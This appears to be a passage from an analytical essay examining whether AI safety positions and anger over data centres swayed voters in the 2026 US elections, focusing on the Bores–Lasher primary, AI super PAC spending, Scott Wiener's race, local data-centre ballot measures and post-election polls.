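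A harder test would show each person two candidates with randomly chosen positions on prices, healthcare, immigration and AI, and ask which one they would vote for. If a candidate's position on AI still changed many choices, that would be much better evidence that it could win votes. Earlier research gives some reason to expect a small effect. A study by Borwein and others, cited by Battiston and colleagues, found that threats to jobs from automation and AI do less than offshoring to increase support for candidates who promise to protect workers.

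## The 2026 elections

On 23 June 2026, Democrats in New York's 12th congressional district held a primary for the seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. The volunteer had been canvassing for Alex Bores, who lost to Micah Lasher, a fellow State Assembly member, by about 39% to 35%. Jack Schlossberg, John F. Kennedy's grandson, finished a distant third. The district, which covers much of Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the primary effectively decided the seat, and Lasher won it in November.

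### How the race became about AI

Bores had led the effort to pass the RAISE Act, a New York State law on AI safety. It requires major AI companies to report on their safeguards against catastrophic risks that could injure more than 50 people, such as an AI melting down nuclear power plants or engineering new viruses (Associated Press, in Newsday, 2026). A catastrophe of that size is far from extinction, but the law is closer to what the volunteer was talking about than most AI laws are.

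Leading the Future, a super PAC network funded by investors and executives including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, opposed the original bill and then accepted a modified version. It later spent about $8 million against Bores. Super PACs that favour AI safety, some of them partly funded by Anthropic, spent $19 million for him, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*. The $13 million figure in NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* covers only one network, Public First. Another super PAC, backed by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, spent $10 million on Lasher.

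### Why Bores lost

Supporters of AI safety can see the result as a near miss. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin credits the backlash with taking Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". If he is right, the AI issue helped a little-known candidate a great deal. But eight Democrats were running for the open seat, and most candidates in a field that large start low because few voters have heard of them. Bores then had $19 million spent on making him better known. Calvin's group also wants AI regulation, so he would prefer this reading.

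Lasher also supported AI safety, which weakens the possible reply that it lost in the place where voters had heard most about it. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. Brad Carson, who runs Public First, wanted Bores to win but said before the vote, "We win either way." Schlossberg had called the RAISE Act "watered down", according to Gizmodo's *The New York Democratic Primaries Are Also a Battleground*. A voter who cared only about AI safety could therefore have chosen Lasher without giving up much. Ruth, the hypothetical bookkeeper, would have been free to choose a candidate based on housing, one of Lasher's main issues.

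A third explanation is that money and endorsements beat Bores. The New Republic took this view, writing that an AI super PAC had spent millions to keep him out of Congress. But his own supporters spent more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Including Bloomberg's $10 million, spending against Bores or for Lasher came to $18 million, compared with $19 million for Bores. Money can explain the result only if some of the spending was much more effective than the rest.

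Some of the money spent on Bores may have backfired. His rivals called him a pawn in a corporate battle, and Schlossberg told him he was "in the middle of a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic". Moore (2026) wrote in *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats*, for NPR, that it was unclear whether the attention had helped or hurt Bores's chances of winning.

Lasher had prominent endorsements from Bloomberg, Governor Kathy Hochul and Nadler, for whom he had once worked. But the party establishment did badly elsewhere in the city. Three candidates endorsed by the left-wing mayor, Zohran Mamdani, won their primaries, and two of them defeated sitting members of Congress. Endorsements like Lasher's may count for more in the 12th district, which is one of the wealthiest in the country.

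Each explanation fits the result, so the result doesn't show which is right. Suppose Bores would have won 20% of the vote if AI had never come up. Talking about AI might have gained him 20 points and the attacks lost him five, or talking about it might have gained him nothing while the advertising added 15 points by making his name familiar. He ends up with 35% in both cases, but a candidate deciding whether to campaign on AI should draw opposite lessons.

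To test how well a message about AI wins votes, a campaign could mail leaflets about AI to a random half of a district's precincts and leaflets about housing to the other half. Election officials publish results by precinct, so the campaign could compare its share of the vote in each half. Nobody appears to have tried this with AI.

### Whether candidates avoided the subject

In his concession speech, Bores told supporters, "I didn't get in this race to make a point about AI." He said powerful people had decided to make an example of him. A week before the vote, he had written in The Nation (2026) that a victory would show other leaders that "running on these issues is viable". The two statements are compatible, since he may have entered the race for other reasons and then found that AI had become its main issue. But if a win would have shown that AI was a viable issue, the loss must be at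 least slight evidence that it was not.

Bores also claimed in the article that Democratic leaders had told candidates in competitive races to avoid the topic of AI. He had an interest in saying so, because it made him look unusually brave, but the claim has some independent support. Futurism (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, reported that party strategists had advised Democrats not to antagonise pro-AI groups, which had more than $300 million to spend. Alex Jacquez, a former White House adviser, described "a chilling effect" on campaigns.

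This differs a little from what Bores claimed, because it is about strategists and a warning about rich opponents. It also does not suggest that the strategists thought AI bored voters. If many candidates took the advice, few voters had a chance to choose between positions on AI, and the election results would understate how much the issue could matter.

### California and the other races

The volunteer had also named Scott Wiener, a state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's San Francisco seat in California's 11th district. Wiener wrote SB 1047, the AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. In preliminary results from the June primary, he took 41% of the vote and Connie Chan, a city supervisor, took about 29% (Rodríguez, 2026, *Wiener, Chan advance to general election for CA's 11th Congressional District*). Pelosi endorsed Chan, but Wiener won in November (CBS News, 2026, *San Francisco voters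 elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi*).

Wiener's victory shows that a candidate who had backed an ambitious AI safety bill could win a seat in Congress. But *Scott Wiener's experience, money, head start put Connie Chan in a hole* (Zhou and Gilman, 2026) attributes his win mainly to those three advantages. Campaign filings showed at least $18 million in spending behind him and $5 million behind Chan. Neither his win nor Bores's loss shows whether AI safety attracts votes.

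By late June, AI super PACs had spent more than $50 million on the 2026 elections, including almost $28 million from groups that favour stricter safety rules and $22 million from groups that favour lighter ones. Rogelberg concluded that AI companies were getting very little in return across 35 races. Winning records can also overstate these groups' influence, because the groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win. Leading the Future endorsed two sitting Democrats, in Oregon and New Jersey, who both won their primaries but might well have won without its help.

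Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. On this view, Leading the Future wants legislators to know that it will target them if they push for AI rules without consulting the industry. It could therefore achieve its aim without changing many votes.

Two races in Utah show how hard it is to find a pattern. Doug Fiefia, a Republican who had defied White House pressure to drop his AI transparency bill, won his race for the state Senate. In a congressional primary, Karianne Lisonbee attacked Representative Blake Moore over a huge proposed data centre and lost. Moore hadn't opposed the project, though he wanted local people to have a say in its water use.

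*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reported that well-funded groups in favour of faster AI development had struggled to turn their money into victories in November. Chow also thought anger over data centres had helped Democrats, who won control of Congress. *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (PBS News, 2026) made a similar connection, noting that Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had included tough positions on data centres in their platforms. Those platforms also contained other policies, so the victories alone can't show which ones won votes.

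### The votes on data centres

On 3 November, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 local US ballot measures on data centres, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

These measures are the clearest case of large numbers of voters acting on something connected with AI. The places that voted on them weren't a random sample, since a measure is most likely to reach the ballot where people are already angry. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which large majorities of voters nationally, and in every state with a close Senate race, opposed having a data centre built in their community.

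The harms people associate with data centres are mostly local. Water was a major complaint about the Utah project. In a poll by Harvard's Salata Institute, 66% said a data centre would raise electricity prices and 58% said it would increase pollution, but nearly two-thirds expected long-term jobs. Overall, respondents rated data centres above petrochemical plants but below car factories and warehouses. The institute's headline was that "local vibes" mattered more than electricity prices, so higher bills may not be the main reason for opposition.

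None of this is evidence that voters fear extinction. Someone who thinks chatbots are harmless may still vote against a data centre because it is noisy and uses a lot of water. Some opponents may have hoped to slow AI down, but the results can't show how many. A resident who fears superintelligence might vote for a data centre because the town needs the tax revenue and the company would otherwise build elsewhere.

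Voters also give up much less by voting on a measure than by choosing a candidate because of AI. Someone could vote against a data centre and, on the same ballot, vote for the candidate with the better housing plan. The measures therefore show which policy voters prefer, but not how important it is to them relative to other issues.

### What voters told pollsters afterwards

Post-election polls seem to conflict on whether AI mattered. In the CBS exit polls, more than half of voters called data centres a major factor in their vote. But Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that in the firm's post-election poll, AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1%.

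The two results are probably compatible. A voter can call several issues major factors, and CBS found that data centres weren't the most important one, while Buchanan's figure appears to count only people who put AI ahead of everything else. The first result is also about data centres and the second about AI, and someone who voted against higher electricity bills may not have thought of that as voting about AI. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) therefore slightly overstated the case in its headline, which it based on a majority of voters calling data centres a top issue.

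Voters could want stricter treatment of the AI industry even if AI didn't decide their vote. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies.

CBS News (2026) concluded that opposition to data centres had benefited Democrats, because most opponents voted for them. It reported that in Ohio, where data centres were an issue in the Senate race, opponents voted for the Democratic winner, Sherrod Brown. But most opponents could have voted Democratic even if data centres changed no votes. For example, if 53% of all voters vote Democratic and their votes are unrelated to their views on data centres, 53% of opponents will also vote Democratic. To show an effect, CBS would need to find a higher Democratic share among opponents than among otherwise similar voters. Most Republicans in the exit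 polls also opposed a local data centre, yet they voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates.

An exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in competitive areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Neither party led on AI in NBC's March poll. Democrats may have gained from campaigning on data centres, but the two polls asked about different subjects, and the exit poll figure comes from Climate Power, an advocacy group with an interest in the result. The lead also doesn't establish that the issue won Democrats any votes.

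No exit poll or post-election survey appears to have asked whether fear of extinction, or of losing control of AI, affected anyone's vote.

Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas, Michigan and elsewhere, said in a *Newsweek* discussion that voters felt the world was "spinning faster and less and less in their control", but weren't angry about any one thing AI was doing. People in that mood would readily agree with a canvasser who said of AI that "we could lose control over it", even if they were thinking of their own lives rather than AI.
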